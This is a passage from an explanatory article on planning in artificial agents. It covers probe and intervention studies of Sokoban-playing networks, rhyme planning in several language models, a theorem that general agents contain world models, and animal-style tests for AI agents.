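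Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the routes became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses around when the probes began to work well.

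A plan that probes can read might still have no effect on what the player does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' patterns to the network's activity, marking the short route as one the player would never use and the long route as the one to start on. They counted a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

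| What they tried to change | Patterns added | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | From the trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From the trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. The random patterns also worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly from one set to the next. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can make the player avoid it. The test was also small, with only 25 distinct handmade levels of each type, each used in eight orientations to make 200. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn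 to plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Certain units store the future direction of a box at each square, and the connections between them encode how a push changes the box's position. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route replace it. The network has thus learned part of a model of the game and uses it to extend and correct its plans.

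"Model-free" describes how engineers trained the Sokoban networks, not how the networks choose their moves. Training by reward produced planning in these networks, so an animal whose behaviour was shaped by reward isn't necessarily acting from habit. Sceptics who explain the ravens' choices by their reward history therefore haven't ruled out planning. That history doesn't show that the ravens plan either, and nobody can yet run the equivalent of Bush's test on a raven.

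### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. They are an interesting case because the basic task doesn't require looking further ahead. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rhyming couplets. Anthropic says the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

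Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers approximated the network with a more readable one, whose active units often correspond to recognisable ideas. Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model steered the line towards "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often rewording the rest of the line to fit. Intervening at other points had no effect in the one poem where they tried it.

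The researchers found units for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. They may have missed some plans because the readable network is an imperfect copy of the model. They studied only one model, and later work on others has produced mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning). Their simplest test was a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" and not "a", the model has to represent "accountant" one word early.

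Of the Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest always wrote "a". The largest model analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the units for the coming word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But they did little to prepare for it, since the rest of the line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training provides little pressure to prepare, because the model always continues from the correct text, even when it would have written a wrong word. Models that have to continue from their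 own mistakes, as in some reinforcement learning, may learn to plan more.

Information about the future can also be present without being used. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on three families of open models and found that the largest in each family encoded the coming rhyme at the line break. They then swapped in the activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line instead of the rhyme encoded at the line break.

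Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma2 9B is much smaller than the Llama model that Ma and Rui tested. The contrast between encoding and use resembles the behavior of the rats that avoided bad hiding places when collecting food but not when hiding it.

Planning a rhyme means looking only a few words ahead, but language-model agents can act over many steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to look for longer plans. It uses a decoder to try to read an agent's whole route through a navigation task from its internal activity, both before and after the agent has reasoned about the task. The decoder must produce every step at once, because if it produced them one at a time, it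 could predict each move from the one before, and the researchers might mistake the decoder's planning for the agent's. Even an accurate decoder would show only that the route was encoded. Testing whether the agent used it would still require an intervention like Bush's.

### Why a capable agent must know how its world works

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof relies only on the agent's behaviour, so it holds however engineers built or trained the agent.

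The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. For example, a stiff door might open on only some pushes. The agent can aim for the door to open at most three times in ten pushes, or more often than that. A capable agent will choose the more likely goal. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by repeating the offer with different numbers and noting where the agent switches, so the agent's choices contain that information.

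If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate *P̂* recovered in this way satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. If an event has a 50% chance and the agent reaches 90% of the best rate, the error is at most about 0.25 when *n* is 10 and 0.05 when *n* is 200. An agent that reaches only 10% of the best rate on goals with 1,000 sub-goals must still be accurate to within about 0.07.

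Richens and colleagues prove that their result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even perfect behaviour of that kind reveals nothing about how the environment works. They also tested their method for recovering a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour, using agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions.

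The original proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that less general agents must also contain a model.

The main limitation, as Richens and colleagues point out, is that the theorem proves that the agent has a model, not that it uses the model to plan. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without looking ahead. There is no causal test here like the one in Sokoban.

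The theorem gives another reason to look for success across many needs and settings in the animal experiments. The more varied the goals a jay can reach, the more it must know about how its world works, including, in principle, its own body. If thirst is part of the state of the world, an agent that can reach many different goals involving later thirst must have learned how thirst changes.

### Giving artificial agents animal tests

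Comparative psychologists have for decades designed tasks that separate understanding from habit, and some AI researchers have borrowed them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena in which trained agents face tasks modelled on animal experiments. These tasks, which covered ten categories of cognition, were the basis of a competition in 2020. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best entries did much worse than a child in every category except retrieving food, internal modelling and judging number. That result is a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

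The organisers kept the test tasks secret, so competitors had to invent their own for training. Otherwise, an agent could have practised each task until it became a habit. A 2023 paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment*, presents the arena as a shared laboratory for psychologists and AI researchers, and notes that the tasks were secret only at first. Once tasks are public, developers can train on them, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

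Training data creates the same problem as an animal's reward history. The ravens had earned food with the stone before their first test, and a language model has almost certainly been trained on many stories in which people pack water for the desert, and probably on descriptions of the spoon test too. If it recommends taking a bottle, it may only be connecting deserts with water, as a child might connect a waterfall with a raincoat. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple tasks that models had probably encountered in training, because models tend to do better on those. For the couplets, they generated new first lines so that the models could not complete them from memory.

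Researchers can control this history much better in an artificial agent than in a bird. They can leave an example out of the training data, stop the agent from learning during the test, and return it to the same starting point after each choice. Raby and colleagues got one informative evening from each of eight jays, whereas a simulated agent can make its first choice thousands of times. Those choices would still come from a single agent, so researchers need to train many agents separately to find out what a training method usually produces. Richens and colleagues repeated their experiment with agents that they retrained ten times.

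An artificial version of the dry-room experiment could combine these advantages. Many separately trained agents would learn in one place that a key opens a chest, and in another that a locked chest stands at the end of a corridor, but they could never carry the key there. Researchers would then offer them a choice at the corridor's entrance between the key and an equally familiar object that had opened a different box. If the agents took the key, researchers could change their internal representation of the corridor chest to match that of the other box. The agents should now switch to the other object if they were looking ahead, but not if they simply valued keys.
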